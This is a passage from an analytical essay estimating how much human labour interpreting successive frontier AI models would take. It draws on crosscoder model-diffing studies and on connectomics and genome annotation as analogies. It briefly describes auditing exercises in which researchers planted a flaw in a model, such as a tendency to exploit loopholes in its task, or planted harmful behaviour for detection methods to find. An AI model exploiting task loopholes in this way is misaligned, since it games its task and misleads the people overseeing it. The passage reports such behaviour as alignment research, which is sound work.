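   f = ReLU(E_A · a_A + E_B · a_B + e)

3. Two decoders try to reconstruct each model's activations from that one list:

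   a_A′ = D_A · f + c_A,  a_B′ = D_B · f + c_B

4. Training reduces the reconstruction errors, along with a penalty on active features. The penalty is larger when a feature has a long column in either decoder. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model B, its column in A's decoder adds to the penalty for no benefit, so training shrinks it.
5. Researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two columns, d_A and d_B:

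   share of B = |d_B| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature. If the lengths were 0.05 and 0.95, the share would be 0.95, and researchers would call the feature exclusive to B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, so about 99 percent were shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, the directions had little in common or were opposed, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model uses those concepts.

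We can't conclude that 99 percent of the work carries over after fine-tuning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues could not immediately make sense of most of the exclusive features, which tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. The penalty in step 4 can also make shared features look exclusive, so *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a newer version of the crosscoder without the penalty.

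Training also has a bias in the other direction, towards shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models and an exclusive feature reduces it for only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried to correct this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, their version found more of the truly exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

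They then compared models from different companies. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Turning up the Qwen feature made Qwen produce propaganda, while turning it down made its answer about Tiananmen Square more truthful. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they found a feature they hadn't known to look for, which controls refusals on copyright grounds.

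These results show that crosscoders can find important differences between unrelated models. They don't show how much the models have in common, because the researchers set the share of exclusive features in advance, at 5 percent of the dictionary. An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may contain just as much information about the Party's positions but represent it differently.

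### What has no counterpart in the older model

Most of this evidence comes from small models or from two versions of the same model. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of an account of one frontier model would carry over to its successor. There are several reasons to expect less to carry over than these studies suggest.

Larger models may learn new kinds of features. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models shared many features, as did the later layers. But the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger models. The researchers suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow, though they call the analysis very preliminary.

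New architectures can make old circuit diagrams obsolete even when the features carry over. In Qwen3.5-2B, three of every four blocks use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. A circuit that depends on a head attending to "Mary" has no exact equivalent in those blocks. Similarly, the routing in a mixture-of-experts model has no counterpart in a dense model, which has no separate experts. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) extends crosscoders to comparisons between these two kinds of model.

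Training has changed too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Claude 3 Sonnet came out before that shift. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the advantage of crosscoders over reused dictionaries grows with fine-tuning's share of the total computing. If they are right, large-scale reinforcement learning would make old dictionaries less useful.

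Reasoning models also write long passages of working before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of their input. The circuits in the Pythia study each explain how a model predicts a single next token. Even if all of them carried over, researchers would still have to explain from scratch how thousands of these predictions combine into a plan, a proof or an attempt to deceive someone, because an account of a model that answers immediately doesn't cover this.

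### The cost of keeping up

The cost of upkeep depends on three things:

upkeep per year = F × (1 − c) × r

F is the work the first account takes, c is the fraction of that work that carries over to the next model, and r is the number of new models a year. Suppose the first account takes 10,000 person-years, a little more than the earlier estimate for describing 34 million features. If 90 percent carries over, each new model takes 1,000 person-years.

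Frontier models don't stay at the frontier for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. That rate would produce about 7.4 new leaders a year.

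| Carry-over | Person-years per new model | Person-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 74,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 37,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 7,400 |
| 99% | 100 | 740 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 74 |

If 90 percent of the work carried over, about 7,400 people would have to work full-time to finish each update before another model took the lead. At $200,000 per person-year, they would cost about $1.5 billion a year. A field of 200 people could keep up only if about 99.7 percent of the work carried over and they did nothing else.

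Following every leading model is probably the wrong goal for any one organisation. A company has full access only to its own models. If it released four a year and 90 percent of the work carried over each time, upkeep would take 4,000 person-years a year. More should also carry over between two models from the same company than between successive leaders, which often come from rivals. But a company that wanted to use the account for safety decisions would need it before release, not seven weeks afterwards.

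The 90 percent figure is an assumption, and the table shows how much the labour estimate depends on it. Raising it to 99 percent would save as much labour as writing every explanation ten times faster.

### Finding the part that changed

The calculation assumes that researchers already know which 10 percent of the account is out of date. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare their aim to version control, the software that shows programmers which lines of a program have changed. That software works because unchanged lines stay identical. But when a developer trains a new model, almost every parameter has a different value, even in parts that do the same job as before, so researchers can only find out whether a part has changed by testing what it does.

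At one minute per feature, checking 34 million features by hand would take about 315 person-years per model, or 2,300 a year at the pace of the index. Software could do the first round of checks, but it would make mistakes. If it caught 90 percent of the features that had changed and wrongly flagged 10 percent of those that hadn't, it would flag about 6.1 million features, half of them unnecessarily, and the update would take 1,800 person-years instead of 1,000. It would also miss 340,000 changed features. Their old explanations would stay in the account, and each new model could add more outdated explanations.

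Real comparisons are less reliable than this. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using it to screen for possible differences, which researchers then verify by changing the features and observing the model. Results also vary between training runs. In three runs with different random starting points, the feature for Party alignment appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. If each run has a two-thirds chance of finding a given difference, three independent runs would take three times as much computing as one and still miss it about 4 percent of the time.

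Developers have some advantages when comparing their own models. A method published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread follows a dictionary through separate stages of fine-tuning to distinguish the effects of new data from changes in the model. It picked out features linked to harmful behaviour that researchers had planted, but it works only on two versions of the same model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through the original training. A developer who did this routinely might be able to keep features labelled as they changed, instead of matching them up afterwards.

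Researchers can also look for differences in what two models write, without examining their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) studies such methods, which need only the access that ordinary customers have. These methods could alert researchers to a new behaviour, but wouldn't show which explanations to revise.

Explanations of circuits are harder to carry over than explanations of single features, because one changed feature can invalidate the explanation of a whole circuit. If each feature has a 90 percent chance of staying the same, and the changes are independent, a ten-feature circuit has about a 35 percent chance of staying intact. Fewer explanations would be lost if the changes were concentrated in a few circuits, as they might be after training on a narrow skill.

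The changed features may also take longer than average to explain, because many would belong to the model's newest abilities, for which researchers have no earlier circuits to guide them. If each took three times as long as a typical feature in the first account, 90 percent carry-over would leave 3,000 person-years of work per model, not counting the time needed to find the changed features.

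## What did automation do for mapping the brain's wiring?

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem in connectomics, the field that maps the wiring of nervous systems. In about forty years, they have gone from tracing a worm's neurons by hand to mapping whole fly brains with software that does most of the tracing, and they have published enough data to show where people's time went. The wiring diagram they produce, called a connectome, lists the neurons and the synapses, the contact points where neurons pass signals to each other.

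### From brain tissue to a wiring diagram

In 1979, Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the activity of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project has since come fairly close to obtaining both, in the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision.

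The researchers recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then removed the tissue and cut it into almost 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses, took six months to photograph the slices.

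Software aligned the images, and a neural network predicted which neighbouring points belonged to the same cell. A second program joined the points into pieces and the pieces into neurons. Another network detected 524 million synapses. The researchers checked a sample against synapses that people had marked and found that 96 percent of the network's detections were real and that it had found 89 percent of the real synapses.

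Tracing errors do more damage than missed synapses. The software can split a neuron by losing track of a branch, or merge two neurons that merely touch, and one merge gives a neuron all of its neighbour's connections. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each slice, the software would have only about a 14 percent chance of following a branch correctly through 20,000 slices. So people have to proofread the tracing by comparing the neurons' shapes with the original images, rejoining split neurons and separating merged ones.

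### Tracing a worm by hand

In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first map of a complete nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They traced the neurons largely by hand through thousands of images and pieced the map together from several worms.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the map cost about $5 million, or $16,500 per neuron. If all of that had paid for labour at $200,000 per person-year, the map would have taken about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 12 neurons. This is only a rough guide, because some of the money went on preparing and photographing the tissue.

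### Three million corrections to a fly brain

An adult fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of one, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software produced a first draft of the map, which scientists, paid proofreaders and volunteers corrected through an online project called FlyWire.

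The proofreaders made just over three million edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate from a sample of timed tasks that each edit took 79 seconds on average, or about 66,000 hours in total. That is 37 person-years at 1,800 hours a year, or 33 at the 2,000 hours they assume. Each 1,800-hour person-year covered about 3,800 neurons.

Two leading members of the project disagree about how long the work would have taken without automation. Sebastian Seung estimates almost 50,000 person-years, according to Princeton University's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain*. Gregory Jefferis told Shin (2023) that it would have taken roughly 2,000 person-years (*Scientists just used A.I. to map a fruit fly's brain*). At the rate achieved in mapping the worm, 12 neurons per person-year, it would have taken about 11,500 person-years. Automation therefore reduced the labour by a factor of at least 60 and perhaps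 as much as 1,500, but nobody has measured the saving directly.

Proofreading has also become faster since the first large fly map, which covered about half a brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives its size as 25,000 neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues say proofreading it took 50 person-years. That is 500 neurons per person-year, less than a seventh of FlyWire's rate. However, some of the gap exists because more than half of FlyWire's neurons are in the parts of the brain that process vision, where neurons are on average only a third as long as those in the central brain.

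When experts proofread 826 neurons in the finished fly map again, the earlier versions scored 99.2 percent for accuracy by volume. But only 44.7 percent of the receiving ends of synapses are attached to a proofread neuron. The share is low because most receiving ends are on thin twigs, which proofreaders added only if they happened to notice them or were looking for them.

Raising that share to 50 percent would require proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. At 79 seconds each, this would take about 8.5 person-years, equivalent to almost a quarter of the labour already spent, for an improvement of about five percentage points. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that further gains must come from better images and software. Fully explaining an AI model could pose the same problem if people had to correct millions of minor features one by one.

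### The unfinished mouse cortex

The MICrONS project took more than seven years and involved more than 150 scientists, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The researchers have separated 84,035 neurons from one another in the larger of the map's two parts. Only 1,433 of these (1.7 percent) have proofread axons, the long branches that carry signals to other neurons, and some of those axons are still incomplete.

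Bae and colleagues report that an axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits and that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At 500 a week, one axon takes between a day and two weeks. The roughly 82,600 remaining axons would take between 370 and 3,700 person-years.

| Map | Neurons | Human labour | Neurons per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, traced by hand (1986) | 302 | About 25 person-years, if the whole cost was labour | 12 |
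| Half a fly brain, traced by software (2020) | 25,000 | 50 person-years of proofreading | 500 |
| Whole fly brain, traced by software (2024) | 139,255 | 37 person-years of proofreading | 3,800 |
| Mouse cortex, traced by software (2025) | 84,035, of which 1,433 have proofread axons | 370 to 3,700 person-years of proofreading left | 23 to 225 |

The mouse figures are lower partly because the neurons are harder to follow. A fly neuron's branches total about a millimetre on average, while one of the proofread mouse axons is almost 19 millimetres long. Progress on the fly brain was therefore a poor guide to the labour needed for a piece of mouse brain, even though that piece has fewer neurons than the whole fly brain.

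Researchers can still use a mostly unproofread map if they know which parts to trust. Automated tracing of dendrites, the branches that receive signals, was accurate enough that 99 percent of the inputs assigned to a neuron were correct. Proofreaders have concentrated on axons that particular studies needed, and outside scientists can now request proofreading of others.

But errors can dominate the results when researchers look for something rare. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a search for pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses. The original map had more than 10,000 such pairs, and automated proofreading identified about 97 percent of them as merge errors. Errors in machine-written explanations of an AI model could likewise dominate the results of a search for a rare behaviour such as deception.

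### The price of a whole mouse brain

A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that photographing the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Proofreading its 70 million neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Proofreading would therefore make up about 96 percent or more of the combined cost.

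Newer methods may have made this estimate too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software has cut important types of error at least tenfold. They say this brings the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, making it affordable to map cubic millimetres of mammalian brain exhaustively. If the same were true of a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions, but no one has shown this at that scale.

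Software is also taking over some of the corrections. NEURD, the program that identified the false pairs, looks for shapes that real neurons don't have, such as an axon attached to the wrong part of another cell. Bae and colleagues used it to make more than 164,000 edits. Januszewski and Jain, of Google, report that adding synthetic neurons to the training data made the company's tracing system, PATHFINDER, faster and more accurate.

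Another approach is to make the tissue easier to trace. E11 Bio (2024) is developing a method called PRISM that makes neurons produce different combinations of protein tags. For example, ten tags, each present or absent, would give 1,024 combinations. If software fails to follow a branch, it can search for nearby pieces with the same combination and join them without human help. E11 Bio itself forecasts that PRISM will make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper.

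For now, researchers are aiming to map pieces of about 10 cubic millimetres, which is 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative expects its mouse programme to take many years, and The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress had cut the initiative's funding by 40 percent and then by another 20 percent. Januszewski and Jain write that checking and annotating even a fly brain still takes years of human effort. In September 2026, they announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons, the result of a ten-year partnership.

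### Predicting activity from wiring

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence each other, but not what they do. The worm is the clearest example, because its wiring has been available for forty years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models combining the wiring with a simulated body and surroundings can now reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviours. But they call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved challenge, and no model they reviewed, for any animal, scored highly on all ten of their criteria.

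Reproducing a behaviour is also weak evidence that a model works the way the worm does. The wiring diagram doesn't show many quantities, such as the strength of each synapse, and modellers can often fit the same recordings with several different sets of values. Researchers have not yet recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. Some now propose switching neurons on and off throughout the worm's nervous system and measuring how the others respond, which would provide information that the wiring diagram lacks.

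The fly has given more encouraging results. Dorkenwald and colleagues describe simulations of the whole brain that fill in the missing quantities with a simple rule:

effect of neuron i on neuron j = k × s × n

Here n is the number of synapses from i to j, k is a constant, and s is +1 if neuron i excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. A neuron with 20 synapses onto another would have four times the effect of a neuron with five. Software predicts the sign by identifying the neuron's chemical messenger from the appearance of its synapses in the images. In tests it identified the right messenger for 94 percent of neurons.

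Researchers used this kind of model to predict how neurons respond to taste, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that whole-brain models have also successfully predicted the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming. This suggests that wiring reveals a lot about function, at least in circuits that run fairly directly from the senses to movement. But the rule is crude, since an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. The map also omits electrical synapses, and most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

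Researchers can also use the fly map to find explanations to test. Besides its two large eyes, a fly has three small ones on top of its head, called ocelli. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the connections from the ocelli to neurons that control the body. Along the way, they found neurons that the ocellus on one side excites and the ocellus on the other side inhibits, so a difference in brightness between the two sides should activate them. They hypothesize that this makes the fly roll until its ocelli face the light. The map made this hypothesis much easier to form, but confirming it would take experiments on living flies.

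In mice, researchers could compare wiring and activity in the same animal. Bae and colleagues report that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across layers and visual areas. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* determined what each neuron responds to by using a neural network trained to predict the neurons' activity. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a similar network, which was trained on recordings of neurons in mice watching videos, without data on how the neurons were wired. Researchers can therefore predict activity in part of a brain without mapping its connections, but they would still have to explain how the network makes those predictions.

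Januszewski and Jain describe a more complete success in the elephantnose fish, where researchers combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict sensory signals. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers only one circuit in one region, so it is closer to an explanation of a chosen behaviour than to an account of a whole brain.

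### How AI models differ from brains

Connectomics automated the tracing of the brain's wiring. Faster tracing has no equivalent benefit for AI developers, because they already have every weight in a network and can easily run experiments on it.

The remaining work is interpretation, which connectomics has automated far less than mapping. Interpretation can be hard even with perfect data, as GPT-2 small and ARC's 432-parameter network show.

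Connectomics is more relevant to correcting mistakes. When software produces the first draft, people spend most of their time fixing it, and the total work can still be very large. Describing 34 million features would take an estimated 9,400 person-years. If automation reduced that by a factor of 60, which is the lower estimate for the fly, about 160 person-years would remain.

That is probably too optimistic for AI models, because tracing errors in brain maps are unusually easy to check. The images usually show whether two pieces belong to the same cell, and a trained volunteer can often tell in about a minute. There is no comparable picture of what a feature means or why a circuit works, and even experts missed many of the problems in AI agents' research.

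Tracing software also had far better training data than interpretability has. Players of EyeWire, an online game, pieced together neurons from a mouse's retina, and Princeton University says that AI models trained on their work became better at tracing. Interpretability has no comparable stock of verified explanations to train on.

Another advantage of fly brains is that the same kinds of neurons recur, both within a brain and between flies. The FlyWire map's 139,255 neurons belong to more than 8,400 types, or roughly 17 neurons per type, so explaining one neuron may help explain many others. Strong connections also largely agreed between FlyWire's fly and the one in the earlier half-brain map, so a description of one fly's neurons is useful for studying other flies. Separately trained AI models have much less in common at the level of single neurons, even when they differ only in their random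 starting points.

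## What did automation do for annotating the genome?

The human genome is about three billion letters long. Anyone can download it, but like a model's parameter file, it comes without an explanation. Biologists distinguish sequencing (reading the letters) from annotation (marking where the genes are and what they do). Machines have made sequencing cheap, but annotation, which is closer to interpretability, isn't finished.

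The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goals of reading human DNA and locating all its genes. It ended in 2003, more than two years early, and cost the US National Institutes of Health about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the *Human Genome Project FAQ* from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. The 2003 sequence covered a little over 90 percent of the genome, and researchers completed the rest in 2022. In *The status of the human gene catalogue*, Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues (2023) write that the first goal has been achieved, but that locating all the genes has been far more complicated than anyone expected.

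### Finding the genes

Cells use a protein-coding gene as instructions for making a protein. They copy the gene into RNA, cut out some pieces and join the rest. For many genes, cells can join the pieces in more than one way, which produces several RNA versions called transcripts. Other genes produce noncoding RNA, which isn't used as instructions for making a protein. The genome also contains pseudogenes, which are defective copies of genes.

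Software can search DNA for statistical signs of a gene, such as a long stretch without a stop signal, or compare the DNA with proteins and RNA that laboratories have already found. Ensembl, a public database with more than 37,000 genomes, relies mainly on automated annotation. But *Ensembl 2025* explains that for humans and mice, the database uses the catalogue from GENCODE, a project that combines software with manual curation.

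GENCODE began with mostly manual work, in which curators moved along each chromosome one gene at a time (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024, *GENCODE 2025*). But one run of a modern sequencing machine can now produce more copies of RNA than all the public human databases held in 2009. The project therefore built TAGENE, a pipeline that adds transcripts under human supervision, and refined it through repeated testing. TAGENE added over 140,000 human transcripts of long noncoding RNA. Between April 2022 and October 2024, the number of human long noncoding RNA genes in GENCODE rose from 19,095 to 35,934.

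Old entries also need work. In about two years, GENCODE modified more than 37,000 existing transcripts and changed almost a quarter of its main human and mouse genes and pseudogenes in some way. Biologists had long considered one of them, the muscle gene *MYH16*, a pseudogene in humans, but newer data showed that cells still make a shortened protein from it.

We can make a rough guess at the labour from the size of the team. Mudge's paper has 56 authors, and the project is about 20 years old. If 56 people had worked on it half-time throughout, the total would be 560 person-years, or about six and a half hours for each of the 156,000 genes and pseudogenes in the two catalogues. Most of that time would have gone into finding genes and describing their structure, not into working out what they do.

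### Counting the genes

Estimates of the number of human protein-coding genes have changed a lot. The 2010 figure comes from *Last rolls of the yoyo* (2017), the 2026 figure from GENCODE's release 50, and the rest from *CHESS* (2018), a paper on another gene catalogue.

| Year | Estimated protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| Before 2001 | Mostly 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 2001 | 31,000 in one paper; 26,588 in another, plus about 12,000 with weak evidence |
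| 2004 | 24,000 |
| 2007 | 20,500 |
| 2010 | 22,333 |
| 2014 | 19,000 |
| 2026 | 19,442 |

Mudge and colleagues say that GENCODE's gene count fell over 20 years largely because people removed or reclassified genes that software had predicted from the DNA alone in the early years. It took people years to find the software's false predictions.

The remaining disagreement is smaller, but it has persisted. *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* (Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress, 2025) compares the three main catalogues, which together list 21,871 coding genes and disagree about 2,603 of them, or almost one in eight. The proportion was about the same in 2018, although annotators have reclassified at least 700 genes since then. Completing the sequence hasn't changed the count much. It revealed 140 apparent new coding genes, but *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene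 set* (2024) reports that most belong to large families of recently duplicated genes and that only a handful are likely to be real additions.

The number of transcripts has grown much faster. GENCODE listed 183,086 transcripts across all gene types in release 12 and 644,292 in release 50. Genes have also become harder to define. Annotators usually treat overlapping transcripts as one gene and look for a gap before the next. Amaral and colleagues warn that as sequencing finds more transcripts that run from one gene into its neighbour, this rule could eventually merge each chromosome into a single "super gene". Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with features, which keep splitting as dictionaries get larger.

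### How many proteins have people reviewed?

UniProt, a public database of proteins from all kinds of organisms, gives a clearer measure of human labour because it keeps human-reviewed entries separate. An expert curator has checked each entry in one section, Swiss-Prot, while software annotates the other, TrEMBL.

UniProt (2026) reports 576,073 reviewed entries in its November 2026 release. Its latest exact count of unreviewed entries, from the January release, is 202,556,314, or about 350 for every reviewed one. UniProt has since been removing many unreviewed entries. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) found that about 141 million entries, including all the reviewed ones, were marked to stay, which would still leave about 245 unreviewed entries for every reviewed one.

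Curators can't catch up by reviewing proteins one by one. Swiss-Prot had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites* (2025), so it has grown by about 1,750 entries a year since the earlier count. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 140 million would take about 80,000 years. The growth rate understates curators' work, because they also update old entries, and reviewing millions of near-identical proteins separately would make little sense.

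Even in the reviewed section, only 21.2 percent of entries have evidence from the protein itself that it exists. For another 66.9 percent, curators infer its existence from similar proteins. Experts can therefore review far more entries than laboratories can test, but they often do so by judging whether a known protein is similar enough to support the label.

UniProt has responded to the flood of sequences by concentrating on selected genomes that represent each species and moving most other unreviewed entries to an archive. This makes the database easier to search and reduces repetition, but some groups of organisms lose a much larger share of their entries than others. By Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's count, only 12.5 percent of virus entries were due to stay. They also found that UniProt had marked an entry for BCR-ABL1, an abnormal protein that drives a form of leukaemia, for removal because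 it doesn't belong to a reference genome, though they don't claim that such cases are common. A catalogue of an AI model's features could also leave out important cases if researchers kept only the typical ones, since the behaviours that worry safety researchers may be rare.

### How errors spread by copying

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often four databases gave the wrong function for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, in 37 well-understood families. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, including TrEMBL, average error rates ranged from 5 to 63 percent across six larger groups of enzymes. Most of the wrong labels named an exact reaction when the evidence supported only a general type.

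*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) found an even worse case by testing 122 proteins from a single class of enzymes in the laboratory. Many didn't carry out the reaction on their label, and the researchers confirmed four other reactions among them. From the proteins' similarities to the rest of the class, they inferred that at least 78 percent of the class might be mislabeled. This was one poorly studied class, so the figure is weak evidence of the average error rate, but it suggests that error rates measured in well-studied families may be too low for the others.

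Errors can spread because software often labels a new protein by copying the label of a similar one. Suppose a laboratory shows that protein A breaks down a certain sugar. Software copies A's label to B, which resembles A, and later copies it from B to C, which resembles B but not A. If B acts on a different sugar, C probably has the wrong label too. If someone then corrects B, C will keep the wrong label unless the database recorded where that label came from.

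UniProt does record this, so users can trace each statement to an experiment, a rule for transferring labels or a prediction program, according to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* (2026). AI agents that explain a model would need similar records, because they could easily use one another's feature labels as evidence when explaining circuits.

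Some errors have a common cause, which can make them easier to find. *ENZYMAP* (2014) describes a database in which incomplete codes for enzyme reactions had been misinterpreted. Of 135 genes with such codes in the bacterium *E. coli*, 58 were linked to the wrong reactions. Once researchers identify the shared cause, they can search for every other entry it affected.

### Predicting what genes do

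A series of contests called CAFA (Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation) has tested software that predicts protein function. The organisers publish a list of proteins, teams submit predictions, and the organisers score the predictions after new experimental results come in. In their 2019 report on the third contest, they concluded that predictions of what proteins do had improved slightly over earlier rounds, but predictions of where in the cell they do it had not.

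The waiting period keeps software from looking up the answers. Interpretability researchers could test AI agents the same way, by collecting their predictions about a circuit before anyone has studied it. This would prevent agents from relying on memorized results, such as the published account of GPT-2 small's name circuit.

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts measurements such as how much RNA cells will make from a gene and where they will cut and join that RNA. To estimate the effect of a mutation, researchers run the model on the DNA with and without the change and compare the results. This helps with DNA outside the protein-coding genes, where biologists have fewer clues. But predicting that a mutation halves the RNA from a gene doesn't explain what the gene is for.

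A large share of human genes still have no known function. Protein-coding genes are relatively well understood, but Amaral and colleagues write that biologists know little about the vast majority of noncoding RNA genes and have no validated way to predict their functions from their sequences. Long noncoding RNA genes make up 57 percent of the main gene types, excluding pseudogenes, in GENCODE's release 50. If 90 percent of them lack a known function, at least half of the genes counted do too. Their names can hide this, because some are named after neighbouring genes whose functions may be unrelated. *FAS-AS1*, for instance, is named after the protein-coding gene it overlaps.

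### Why a genome is easier to keep up with

Biologists can spend decades on the human genome because it changes very slowly and they all study essentially the same one. An explanation of a gene written in 2005 may still be useful today, and laboratories around the world can correct it and add to it. An AI model, by contrast, may stay at the frontier for only a few weeks, and often only the company that built it can examine its parameters.

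Moving annotations between versions is hard even when the underlying genome is the same. Amaral and colleagues report that many clinical laboratories still use a reference sequence that was replaced in 2014. The old and new versions number positions differently, and the old one lacks some genes. Even for genes that didn't change, no standard method converts positions without introducing errors. Two successive AI models usually have far less in common than two versions of one genome.

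Medicine also gives people a strong reason to keep improving the catalogue. In one case, doctors missed the genetic cause of a patient's seizures because the catalogue lacked parts of the gene *CDKL5*. They found the cause only after annotators added the missing parts. An AI company would have less reason to correct the account of a model it no longer sells, unless most of the corrections also applied to its current models.

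Annotators can also use evidence from evolution, which AI researchers lack. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, and different groups can specify the same building block of a protein, as GAA and GAG do. If a stretch of DNA codes for a useful protein, most of the differences between species should be harmless ones like this, because natural selection tends to remove mutations that damage the protein. Software can look for this pattern across many species without any information about what the protein does.

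AI models have no comparable record. Researchers can look for features that appear in several separately trained models, but a feature found in only one model could still matter for that model's behaviour. Individual parts are easier to test in a model, though. Checking the enzymes took laboratory experiments on 122 proteins, while software can turn off 122 features and record the effects in minutes.

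## Could automation finish the job before it is needed?

Biologists can spend decades annotating one genome, but an explanation of an AI model is most useful before people depend on the model for something important. Whether automation could produce that explanation in time depends on how fast interpretability improves and how soon dangerous models arrive. Several researchers have predicted dates for one or both of these developments, although they don't all mean the same thing by understanding a model.

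### Forecasts and goals

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, even for very advanced systems. That would be between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the powerful models could arrive.

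A scanner also provides much less than a complete account. Doctors can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing what every cell does. Amodei describes a trial in which Anthropic had one team give a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and had other teams try to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some found interpretability tools useful. But these teams knew there was a flaw to find, which people testing a new model don't know.

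Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, has given the boldest date. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host introduces him as predicting that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". Ho calls himself very biased, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. His main reason for optimism, which Olah and Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* also give, is that researchers have much better access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain. Ho adds that the field already has a metric to improve, the percentage of a network that researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they have extracted.

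Neither reason shows that automation could finish the job by 2028. ARC has perfect access to its 432-parameter network and still can't explain it. Reconstruction scores can also make an explanation look better than it is, as the 98.2 percent score for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary did.

Neel Nanda has moved in the opposite direction. After interviewing him in July 2025, Wiblin wrote that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda doesn't expect researchers to overcome the technical and practical barriers before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. Because his objection is partly about time, much faster research or slower deployment would weaken it. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks that even without full understanding, picking up 90 percent of the concepts a model uses, 90 percent of the time, would help a lot alongside other safeguards.

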